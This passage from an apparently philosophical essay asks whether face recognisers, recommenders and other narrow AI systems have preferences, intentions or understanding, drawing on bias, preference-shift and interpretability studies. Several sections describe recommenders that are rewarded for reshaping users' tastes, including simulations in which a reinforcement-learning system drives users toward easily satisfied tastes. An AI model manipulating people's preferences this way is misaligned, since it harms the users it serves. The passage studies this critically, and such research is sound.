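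A bias towards popular items can also serve some groups of people worse than others. If video B is in Welsh, for example, the crude recommender gives Welsh speakers who would rather watch B a worse service than everyone else, even though it has no record of which language they speak.

### What a preference would add

Cognitec's training and threshold explain its false matches, a gap in a dictionary explains the unwanted "outwit", and early clicks explain video A's success. If "the system prefers white faces" means more than a thin preference, it should help us predict something we couldn't predict from these explanations. The most natural prediction, that the program would also be best at finding white people, was wrong.

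It is fair to say that these systems have only a thin preference, as long as "only" doesn't suggest that the effects are small. If the police question a Black woman because of a false match, she has the same complaint whether or not the program was in any sense against her.

Someone who thinks a biased output shows a preference can point out that a trained-in bias is stable. It is part of the network's weights, so every copy installed by a police force, airport or shop has it, and it persists with photographs the network has never seen. We also attribute biases to people who don't know they have them. If an interviewer gave the same application a lower mark when it carried a foreign name, and sincerely denied doing so, many of us would say that she prefers applicants with familiar names, and the recogniser's bias may be steadier than hers.

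A functional preference steers behaviour towards an outcome as conditions change, so stability alone is not enough. The system described in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* illustrates the difference. Essex Police used live cameras and Corsight software to look for people on a watchlist. A Cambridge University study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that a separate test by the National Physical Laboratory found correct matches for 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

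Being easier to recognise is a disadvantage on a police watchlist. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, said the higher chance of identification for Black people warranted further investigation. At an office gate, the same bias would be an advantage, because Black employees would get in with fewer failed attempts. A guard prejudiced against Black people would change his behaviour to disadvantage them in both places, trying to catch more of them on the street and to let fewer of them through the gate. The software would behave the same way in both places, and whether Black people gained or lost would depend on what the operator used it for.

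The comparison with the interviewer is also weaker than it looks. We suspect her of a preference partly because we expect it to show up elsewhere, for example in how she explains a candidate's late arrival or whom she sits next to at lunch. If she gave low marks only because she misread unfamiliar names, and stopped when someone printed the names in larger type, we would call it a reading problem. A face recogniser doesn't act in other settings as she does, so it would be unfair to demand that kind of evidence. But we can still vary the lighting, the threshold and the use of the gate, and nothing in the tests suggests that the program compensates for such changes to keep a group at a disadvantage.

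It is harder to deny that a system has a preference when its bias survives retraining. Suppose developers train SmartCredit, the imagined loan program, on the decisions of a clerk who is prejudiced against an ethnic minority. When they remove ethnicity from the data and retrain the program, it gives low ratings to the neighbourhoods where the minority lives. When they remove addresses too, it uses the names of schools. The method changes each time the developers block it, but the outcome for the minority stays the same. This looks a lot like the guard who moves on from clothes to identity cards.

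The resemblance disappears when the developers replace the clerk's decisions with accurate records of who repaid their loans. The retrained program will use schools only as far as they help to predict repayment, and it won't look for another way to reject the minority. The functional preference against the minority was the clerk's, and the program reproduced its effects because it was trained to match his decisions.

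## Whether a recommender tries to change its users

A woman who notices that she now spends her evenings on angry political videos may say that the feed has been trying to turn her into someone who watches them. Her complaint combines three claims:

- The feed has changed her, so she would have different tastes, opinions or habits if it had shown her other things.
- The feed's objective rewards changing her, so the system scores better if she changes than if she stays as she was.
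- The feed intends to change her, and shows her the videos for that purpose.

A café that plays jazz may give its customers a taste for jazz even if the owner chose the music only because he likes it. If customers who like jazz stay longer and order more, he has an incentive to spread the taste, even if he has never thought about it. He intends to spread it only if he plays the music for that reason.

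Even the claim that the feed has changed her can be hard to check. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that preferences and behaviour influence each other, and that behaviour often comes first. Someone who watches a chess video because it was at the top of her feed may come to like chess. Or she may have liked chess all along and never had the chance to watch any. In both cases the platform's records show a user who once watched no chess and now watches a lot.

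### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a recommender can predict what people will do more accurately if it makes them more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022) repeat the claim in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Suppose one man clicks on half the posts he sees, on all sorts of subjects, and nobody can tell in advance which half. Another clicks on 95% of posts about one football club and ignores everything else. A feed showing only posts about that club gets nearly twice as many clicks from the second man as any feed gets from the first. An objective that counts clicks over several months would therefore reward turning the first man into someone like the second.

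Russell's claim is about an incentive, which arises when training gives a recommendation credit for what the user does later. A system that learns from stored records doesn't have this incentive, because it can't make the people in those records more predictable. Its training rewards it only for predicting them better. The claim is not evidence that any platform's users have become more predictable, or that any system has chosen its recommendations to make them so.

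### News, outrage and the training horizon

Suppose a recommender shows a man either news or outrage each day, and its objective is his engagement. News yields 0.5 a day. Outrage yields 0.3 on the first day because he finds it unpleasant, but he comes to like it, and it yields 0.8 on each later day.

Over one day, news wins by 0.5 to 0.3. Over five days, the totals are

- news: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5
- outrage: 0.3 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.5

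A system trained on one day's engagement has no incentive to start showing outrage, because doing so lowers engagement on the first day and the later gains aren't counted. Only a system trained on the longer horizon is rewarded for changing the man's taste. Two days is long enough, since outrage is already ahead by then, 1.1 to 1.0.

The system with the one-day horizon may still change him. If it shows him outrage on the first day, by accident or to collect data, it will correctly predict on the second day that outrage will yield 0.8 and news 0.5. It will then keep showing outrage, and his taste will end up the same as if the system had had an incentive to change it.

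A company can also introduce a longer horizon without changing how it trains the system. Suppose its engineers have two ranking formulas, one that favours news and one that favours outrage. They try each on a different group of users for five days and keep the one that produces more engagement, which will be the one that favours outrage. Nothing in that formula refers to users' future tastes, but choosing between formulas this way rewards changing those tastes.

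### Changes that no objective rewards

Lankireddy and colleagues mathematically modelled a recommender whose bandit algorithm treats users' tastes as fixed, when they actually drift towards whatever it recommends. If the recommender mostly repeats what has worked and seldom experiments, it can polarise its users, even though its objective does not reward polarisation.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) found a related process in experiments with hundreds of people. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one, and could then "highlight" it, much like sharing or liking it. Clicks and highlights moved an article up the list for later participants. In the most extreme version of the model behind the experiment, a click adds one point to an article's popularity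 and a highlight adds another hundred.

People with extreme views highlight articles more often, so a ranking that rewards highlights moves articles that appeal to them up the list, where more moderate people see and click on them. In a study by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people clicked on more extreme articles when the ranking rewarded highlights and gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants separate lists than they did under a neutral ranking. As with popularity bias, a simple count of past responses was enough to produce this result. The study measured what people clicked on and didn't test whether their opinions changed.

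### Simulated users whose tastes can move

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the incentive on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and he valued an item more the closer its direction was to his own. His taste gradually moved towards directions he expected the feed to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them, much as Russell's claim suggests.

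One recommender maximised engagement with the next choice only. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a series of choices. A third also used reinforcement learning, but with a penalty for moving users' tastes too far. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Next choice only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a penalty |
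|---|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes he started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes he would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted recommender. But judged by users' original tastes, the items they chose were worth almost nothing. Reinforcement learning had moved their tastes into one small region of the circle. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, though less far. The penalty prevented most of the movement but reduced reinforcement learning's engagement by 30%.

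These results come from simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The simulation therefore shows that such a system can find and exploit this kind of incentive where one exists, but not that real users' tastes change in this way or that changing them would increase a recommender's reward.

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning on real platforms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a reinforcement learning component in YouTube's recommender changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests. A gain of that size could come from matching videos to people's existing tastes, changing their tastes, or both, and we can't tell which from watch time alone.

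Ashton and Franklin also object to treating every departure from "natural" tastes as suspect. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. He would welcome a cookery feed that gave him a taste for them, but a penalty like the one in the simulation could count that change as harm. They argue that a recommender needs to know which preferences people want to have. Whether a user wants a change helps determine whether it is manipulative, but it doesn't show whether the system intended it.

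### A sleep campaign that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, it gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos, so it added at most one reminder to each person's feed.

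The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, users with the boosted reminders spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Their total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

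Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so the effect on people who received one because of the boost must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminder nearly doubled these people's late-night use during the campaign. They acknowledge that this is unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and related entertainment. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The bonus forced it to show one. After the users responded with interest, the system raised its estimates and kept recommending similar videos for weeks. This resembles the accident in the example of news and outrage, except that these users may have liked such videos all along.

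Several results fit this explanation. After the campaign, games, anime and sport made up a larger share of these users' feeds, and books made up a smaller share. The kinds of video that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans had already been seeing. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that the celebrities had just made people like the app more.

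But Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the reminders worked as advertising. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered on almost every subject. The researchers expected the largest changes in the feeds of people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are small and not statistically significant.

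"It wanted to keep them awake" is a worse explanation. Before the campaign, the system usually ranked the reminders too low to show them, even though they turned out to be very good at keeping people on the app. The company's staff added the bonus, and the campaign's stated purpose was to get people to bed. If viewers had closed the app as soon as a celebrity appeared, the same learning process would have made the system show them fewer of those videos.

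The results are consistent with the system ranking videos by how people will probably respond to them. They are also consistent with the system having wanted to keep people awake all along and not having found out how. The first description is simpler, and it also explains why the system shows people games at noon, when they don't need to be kept awake.

### The feed on X and political opinions

The sleep campaign changed people's habits. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed can also change opinions. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

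About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
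|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side.

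Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off to the accounts people began following while they used it. The feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users began following them. Users who followed such accounts kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, so they continued to see the posts.

This may also explain why researchers working with Meta found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they moved Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Gauthier and colleagues also found no detectable effect when people on X switched the algorithm off, and they would have reported no effect if they had tested only that change.

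However, the comparison between switching on and switching off is not random, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

The experiment is good evidence that X's feed changed its users' opinions, but it doesn't show why the system ranked posts as it did. The algorithmic feed showed conservative posts somewhat more often than the chronological one, and showed less than half as many posts from news organisations. Its posts also had nearly five times as many likes on average. A formula that promotes posts likely to get a response could shift opinions as a by-product, if those posts leaned to one side politically. A formula that somebody had adjusted to favour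 conservative posts could produce the same shift. Neither explanation requires an objective that rewards the system for changing people's minds.

### A formal test of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that researchers can apply to machines. An agent intends its action to cause an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

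In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew it would burn.

We can apply this to the recommender that shows outrage because it was trained on five days of engagement. Suppose that the man will acquire a taste for outrage by the second day whatever the recommender shows him on the first. It could then show news on the first day and outrage on the other four, for a total of

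0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.7

This beats the 3.5 the recommender gets by showing outrage throughout. Once the change in his taste is guaranteed, it no longer has a reason to show outrage on the first day. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intended to change his taste by showing outrage that day.

The recommender with the one-day horizon gives a different result. If it shows outrage on the second day, after an accident on the first, that is because he already likes outrage. It would make the same choice if he were guaranteed to keep this taste, so it doesn't intend to preserve it. The short-video platform's recommender, as Luo and colleagues describe it, seems similar. A system that ranks videos by viewers' predicted responses would still put the same ones first if viewers were certain to stay up until three in the morning whatever it showed them.

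A recommender can more easily intend that people watch than intend to change them. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets a reward whenever its user watches something. It can show him videos that match his taste or videos that are addictive. If it shows the addictive ones, it intends him to watch, because if he were certain to watch anyway, it could show him any other video and do just as well. But if he falls asleep with the app running, it doesn't intend the viewing that follows, because nothing it showed could have affected whether that happened. "The feed wants me to keep watching" may therefore be true of a recommender that doesn't intend to change anyone.

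This kind of intention is less demanding than Bratman's because it doesn't require a commitment that resists reconsideration. But the definition depends on what the agent believes about the effects of its actions, and such beliefs are hard to read from a network's weights. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which researchers ensure the outcome by other means and check whether the system acts differently.

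They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course. Both had been rewarded for collecting coins. A similar check could test Crook's high rating of a video recommender's goal-directedness.

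The behavioural version can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it, but it is at least as likely that naming the explosive made GPT-4 treat the request as dangerous. Real systems don't always find the best response to a change in their situation, and the behavioural version is certain to agree with the original definition only for systems that do.

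### The data needed to test a real feed

To apply the test to a deployed recommender, researchers would need to know what the system is rewarded for in training and how long after a recommendation a user's response still counts. They would also need to know how the company chooses between versions of the system, because a five-day trial can introduce an incentive that isn't in the ranking formula.

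They would then need records of how different recommendations affect people over the following weeks, preferably from experiments that assign recommendations at random. Ordinary logs are not enough if the existing system never shows certain videos to certain users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, in discussing YouTube's method, that reweighting the data cannot recover an outcome that nobody has observed.

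Finally, the researchers would have to guarantee the effect whatever the system recommends, and then retrain the system, because fixed weights couldn't respond to the guarantee. In the example of news and outrage, they could train two copies of the recommender in a simulation based on these records. The first copy would learn from users who acquire a taste for outrage only after seeing some, and the second from users who acquire it by the second day whatever they see. If the first copy starts with outrage and the second starts with news, the change in taste was the reason for showing outrage. If both start with outrage, there was some other reason. The researchers should also train a third copy with an irrelevant outcome guaranteed, to check that the system doesn't change its choices in response to just any difference in the simulation.

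Normally, only the company that runs a recommender could do all this. Outsiders can't learn from the code that X published in August 2026 how particular posts affect people over the following weeks. Gauthier and colleagues measured such effects with surveys and a browser extension, but they couldn't retrain the system. Luo and colleagues had detailed logs from the platform they studied, but the platform wouldn't disclose the size of the bonus it had given the sleep reminders.

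## Whether accurate performance amounts to understanding

If a spell-checker found every mistake in a letter, its user might say that it understood what she had written. She would be right in the thin sense of "understand", but whether she was right in the demanding sense would depend on how the program found the mistakes. Much of the evidence on how narrow systems get their answers comes from experiments with image classifiers, face recognisers and networks trained on board games or planetary orbits.

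### Understanding as an ability and as a grasp of dependence

Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, defends the view that a person understands a subject if she can extract the relevant information and use it to answer questions in that subject. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's history exam can answer those questions but will struggle with this year's.

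On another account, to understand something is to grasp how its parts or causes depend on one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* cites Stephen Grimm's suggestion that what we understand is like a structure whose elements depend on each other. Someone who understands why an iron bar rusted can also say what would have happened in dry air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for the philosopher Robert Nozick, an explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding also covers those it would have had if things had been different.

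The two accounts overlap, because a good enough exam would include "what if" questions. Strevens (2024) even treats grasping as an ability, arguing that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. But the accounts give different results for a system that gets its answers in an odd way, such as a program that looks up every answer in an unimaginably long list. The program would pass any exam the list covered, so on a pure ability account it would understand the subject. On the dependence account it would not, because nothing in a list of answers represents how one thing depends on another.

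### "I got a letter form my aunt"

A dictionary lookup misses the typo in this sentence, "form" for "from", but a checker that uses the neighbouring words will probably flag it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "from" follows "letter" once in 20 times and "my" follows "from" once in 50, while "form" follows "letter" once in 10,000 times and "my" follows "form" once in 2,000. Suppose also that people who want "from" type "form" once in 1,000 times, and that people who want "form" type it correctly 95% of the time. The scores are

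- "from", mistyped: 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.000001
- "form", typed correctly: 1/10,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.95 = 0.0000000475

"From" wins by about 21 to 1. The calculation doesn't use the word "aunt", so the program would make the same correction if the letter came from a bank or a solicitor. It doesn't need a concept of an aunt or a letter to do this.

Suppose a typographer writes "I got a letter form my aunt had designed", where "letter form" means the shape of a letter in a typeface. The sentence is correct, but it contains the same three words, "letter form my", so the program changes it too. A neural corrector that processes the whole sentence might leave it alone.

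The ability account requires a spell-checker to get such pairs right over a wide range of sentences. The simple dictionary checker fails, the context checker does better, and a good neural corrector does better still. The dependence account also requires the program's answers to come from a representation of how the right word depends on the rest of the sentence. Correct answers to both sentences would be some evidence of such a representation, but a network could also get them right because it has learned that "had" three words after "form" usually means that "form" is correct.

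### Success through incidental cues

Image classifiers have often succeeded by learning shortcuts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

The simplest case in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other places. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position and had learned nothing useful about what they look like.

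At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures perfectly. A network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would automatically go by shape, but nothing in the training data favours that rule. Testing on more pictures of the same sort can't reveal which rule a network has learned. Researchers have to vary the cues separately, for instance by changing the size of the shapes to detect a network that counts white pixels. A network's design also limits which rules it can learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the picture, could not have learned to go by location.

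Similarly, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and some hospitals had much more pneumonia than others. Suppose 80% of hospital A's scans show pneumonia and 10% of hospital B's do. If the two supply equal numbers of scans, a classifier that answers "yes" for every scan from A and "no" for every scan from B is right 85% of the time. At a third hospital that uses A's tokens but where only 20% of scans show pneumonia, it is right 20% of the time.

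Taking shortcuts does not show that a system understands nothing. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. The researchers had been wrong about what the rats had learned, but this doesn't mean that rats have no grasp of mazes. Likewise, the star network had learned a real regularity, but it was about positions.

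Geirhos and colleagues were describing the networks of 2020 and earlier, which relied heavily on texture. They show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks of the time classified as an elephant. Later tests suggest that face recognisers use more than local texture. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024), Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole edited photographs of faces. In some they moved the eyes apart or changed the distance between nose and mouth, and in others they replaced the eyes or mouth with another person's. Both networks they tested responded to both kinds of change, but altered distances changed the embeddings more than replaced features did. A network that matched patches of skin and eye regardless of their arrangement should have shown the opposite. In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like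 shape bias in face similarity judgments* (2025), Strehle and Tong found that a face-trained network gave shape a similar weight to people when comparing computer-generated faces, though they describe the earlier evidence as mixed.

Passing such a test rules out only one shortcut. A network that uses the shape of a face may still rely on the lighting in the police station where the photograph was taken.

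### Upside-down faces

People recognise upside-down faces less well than upright ones, and the difference is larger than for other objects. Psychologists have long taken this "face inversion effect" as a sign that the brain handles faces in a special way. If a face recognition program shows the same effect, that may seem to be evidence that it sees faces somewhat as we do.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, compared three kinds of convolutional network. One was trained to tell people's faces apart, another to classify objects, and a third to classify objects and detect faces. The third had as much exposure to faces as the first. Only the networks trained to tell faces apart showed the inversion effect. They also resembled people in doing worse with faces from less familiar races and in how they arranged faces by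 similarity.

Two further experiments help to explain the result. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, and one trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones. So the effect arises when a system learns to make fine distinctions among things it nearly always sees the same way up, whether or not those things are faces.

The division between kinds of training may be less sharp than the experiment suggests, since *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) traces some face processing to training on objects alone. The effect may also have more than one cause in people. In *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*, Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023) tested a man called Claudio, whose face is upside down relative to most of the faces he has seen. If experience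 alone explained the effect, he should have been much better with the orientation he saw most. He was better with it on one task, but orientation made no difference when he detected faces or matched identities. The researchers concluded that most people's advantage with upright faces comes from evolved mechanisms as well as experience.

Another explanation, according to *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, is how the eye is wired to the brain. The visual field is laid out on the cortex so that turning a face upside down leaves each feature looking the same but disrupts their arrangement. A network that received faces in this layout still recognised 50% of familiar faces when they were upside down. The network reproduces the human effect, but the cause is the format of its input.

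Shared behaviour of this kind can show that a certain sort of training is enough to produce an effect. It also counts against the crudest shortcuts, because a network that recognised people by the colour of the background would do equally well with the picture upside down. But it can't show that the network and the person process faces in the same way. In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that a network fully matches people only if it also relies on equivalent features of the face. To find out which features drove the answers, they had people rate how similar random computer-generated faces were to four people they knew, and predicted those ratings from the internal states of five networks.

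The inversion effect is a weakness that trained networks share with humans. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) reports another: trained networks also tend to see faces in things that have none. Shared mistakes are good evidence that similar pressures shaped both systems, since two systems rarely go wrong in the same way by accident. But answering "what if" questions about faces is a separate ability, and neither experiment tests for it.

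### What a network learned from lists of Othello moves

To find out whether a network represents how things depend on one another, researchers need a subject in which the dependencies are fully known. Board games are convenient for this. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A single move can change many squares, including some far from the new disc.

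Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown the board or told the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Li and colleagues found evidence in 2023 that the network keeps track of the state of the board, rather than relying on superficial patterns such as one square often following another. They compared it to a creature that overhears your game through the window and starts calling out legal moves. If you looked outside and found two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matched your board, you would conclude that the creature was following the game.

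Such findings come from probes, small models that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. If a probe succeeds, the numbers contain that information. To see whether the network also uses it, researchers change the numbers and check whether the chosen moves change as if a disc had turned over. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the accepted picture as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its model of the board, then uses that model to predict legal moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that needed no labelled examples.

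In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested instead whether such a network would rely on the board when learning something new. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that relied on the board should treat those sequences alike and treat different boards differently.

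On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make this network rely more on the board, although it raised the first score for several other designs.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks instead recovered "enough of" the board to find the next move. When they trained a network to write down the whole board, it often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. A system whose only task is to name a legal move doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves.

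The two sets of results are compatible, because a probe shows what information a network contains, while Vafa and colleagues' test shows what the network relies on when it has little information. Together the results suggest that the network keeps track of the board to predict moves and does not readily use it for anything else. A person who understood the position could say at once which player had more discs. When Vafa and colleagues set that as a new task, the networks that had relied more on the board in the first test learned it better.

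### Planets without gravity

The same researchers ran a larger experiment on planetary orbits, modelled on the advance from Kepler to Newton. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that planets move in ellipses, but he couldn't say why they did. Newton could derive the ellipses from a law of gravitation and apply the same law to problems other than orbits.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999).

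They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they gave it a similar task on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. Three of the formulas left out distance, so under them the force would stay the same if a planet were twice as far from the sun, when it should fall to a quarter.

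The formulas do not show that the network uses them as laws, since this kind of search returns a formula even for answers that follow no pattern. But a comparison system with direct access to the masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time, so the test was fair.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network to find the reason. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial embedding. Neighbouring bins therefore started with embeddings no more alike than those of distant bins, and training only partly corrected this. In the embeddings, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can't reliably calculate the distances it needs to work out gravity.

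Liu and colleagues gave the network plain coordinates instead of bins, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how much of the earlier path it could use. With the first two changes and a long memory, the network fitted ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler had. With a short memory, it developed internal states that represented forces.

The reason is that Newton's laws need very little history. For a short time step, a planet's next position is roughly

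next = 2 × now − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Take a planet that circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration there 1 as well, and a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), with the sun pulling it in the direction (−1, 0). Its next position is

(2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0 + 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199)

which is back on the circle. A network that can look only at the last few positions can't fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, so calculating the pull of the sun is the best method left to it.

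The two methods agree as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a comet hits it and changes its speed, the formula works again as soon as there are two positions from after the collision, while an ellipse fitted to the whole history describes the planet's old path. On the dependence account, this kind of difference separates understanding from accurate prediction, so the designers' decision about memory determined whether the network understood or only predicted accurately.

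### A theorem about general agents

These experiments do not show whether a system could do very well without any model of its subject. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one class of systems could not.

"World model" is a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers have used it for everything from video generators to learned simulators. In the Othello experiments it means a record of the current state of the board. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given next situation.

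Their agent is a system that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can have several steps, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate, δ, which means that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If it meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, then anyone who can observe its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its surroundings. For a probability P, the error is at most

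√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a door opens on 80% of a robot's pushes, and the robot's failure rate is 10%. Its choices reveal the 80% figure to within about 8 percentage points if it can handle goals of 51 steps, or 0.8 points if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot can aim for a door to open at least eight times in ten pushes, or at most seven times, and its first move commits it to one or the other. If the door opens 80% of the time, "at least eight" has a 68% chance, so a competent robot will choose that. If the choice is instead between "at least nine" and "at most eight", "at least nine" has only a 38% chance, so the robot should choose "at most eight". An observer can infer the probability from the point at which the robot switches. A robot with no information about the door could not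 switch at the right point for every door.

A second theorem covers agents concerned only with what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and prove that the choices of even a perfect one reveal nothing about the probabilities. Suppose pushing a door opens it 80% of the time and pulling opens it 60% of the time. Pushing is the better action, but it would still be better if the figures were 30% and 10%. A myopic agent only has to know which action is better, and it can know this without knowing how often either works.

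None of the three narrow systems meets the conditions of the first theorem. The spell-checker chooses a word and the face recogniser gives a score, and neither pursues multi-step goals. A feed that ranks videos by watch time on the current visit is close to the myopic case. Reinforcement learning would give a recommender a longer horizon, but the recommender would still pursue one goal, such as total watch time, and the theorem requires an agent that can achieve many different goals on request. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly observe, but a system with a single fixed task is still far less general than those agents.

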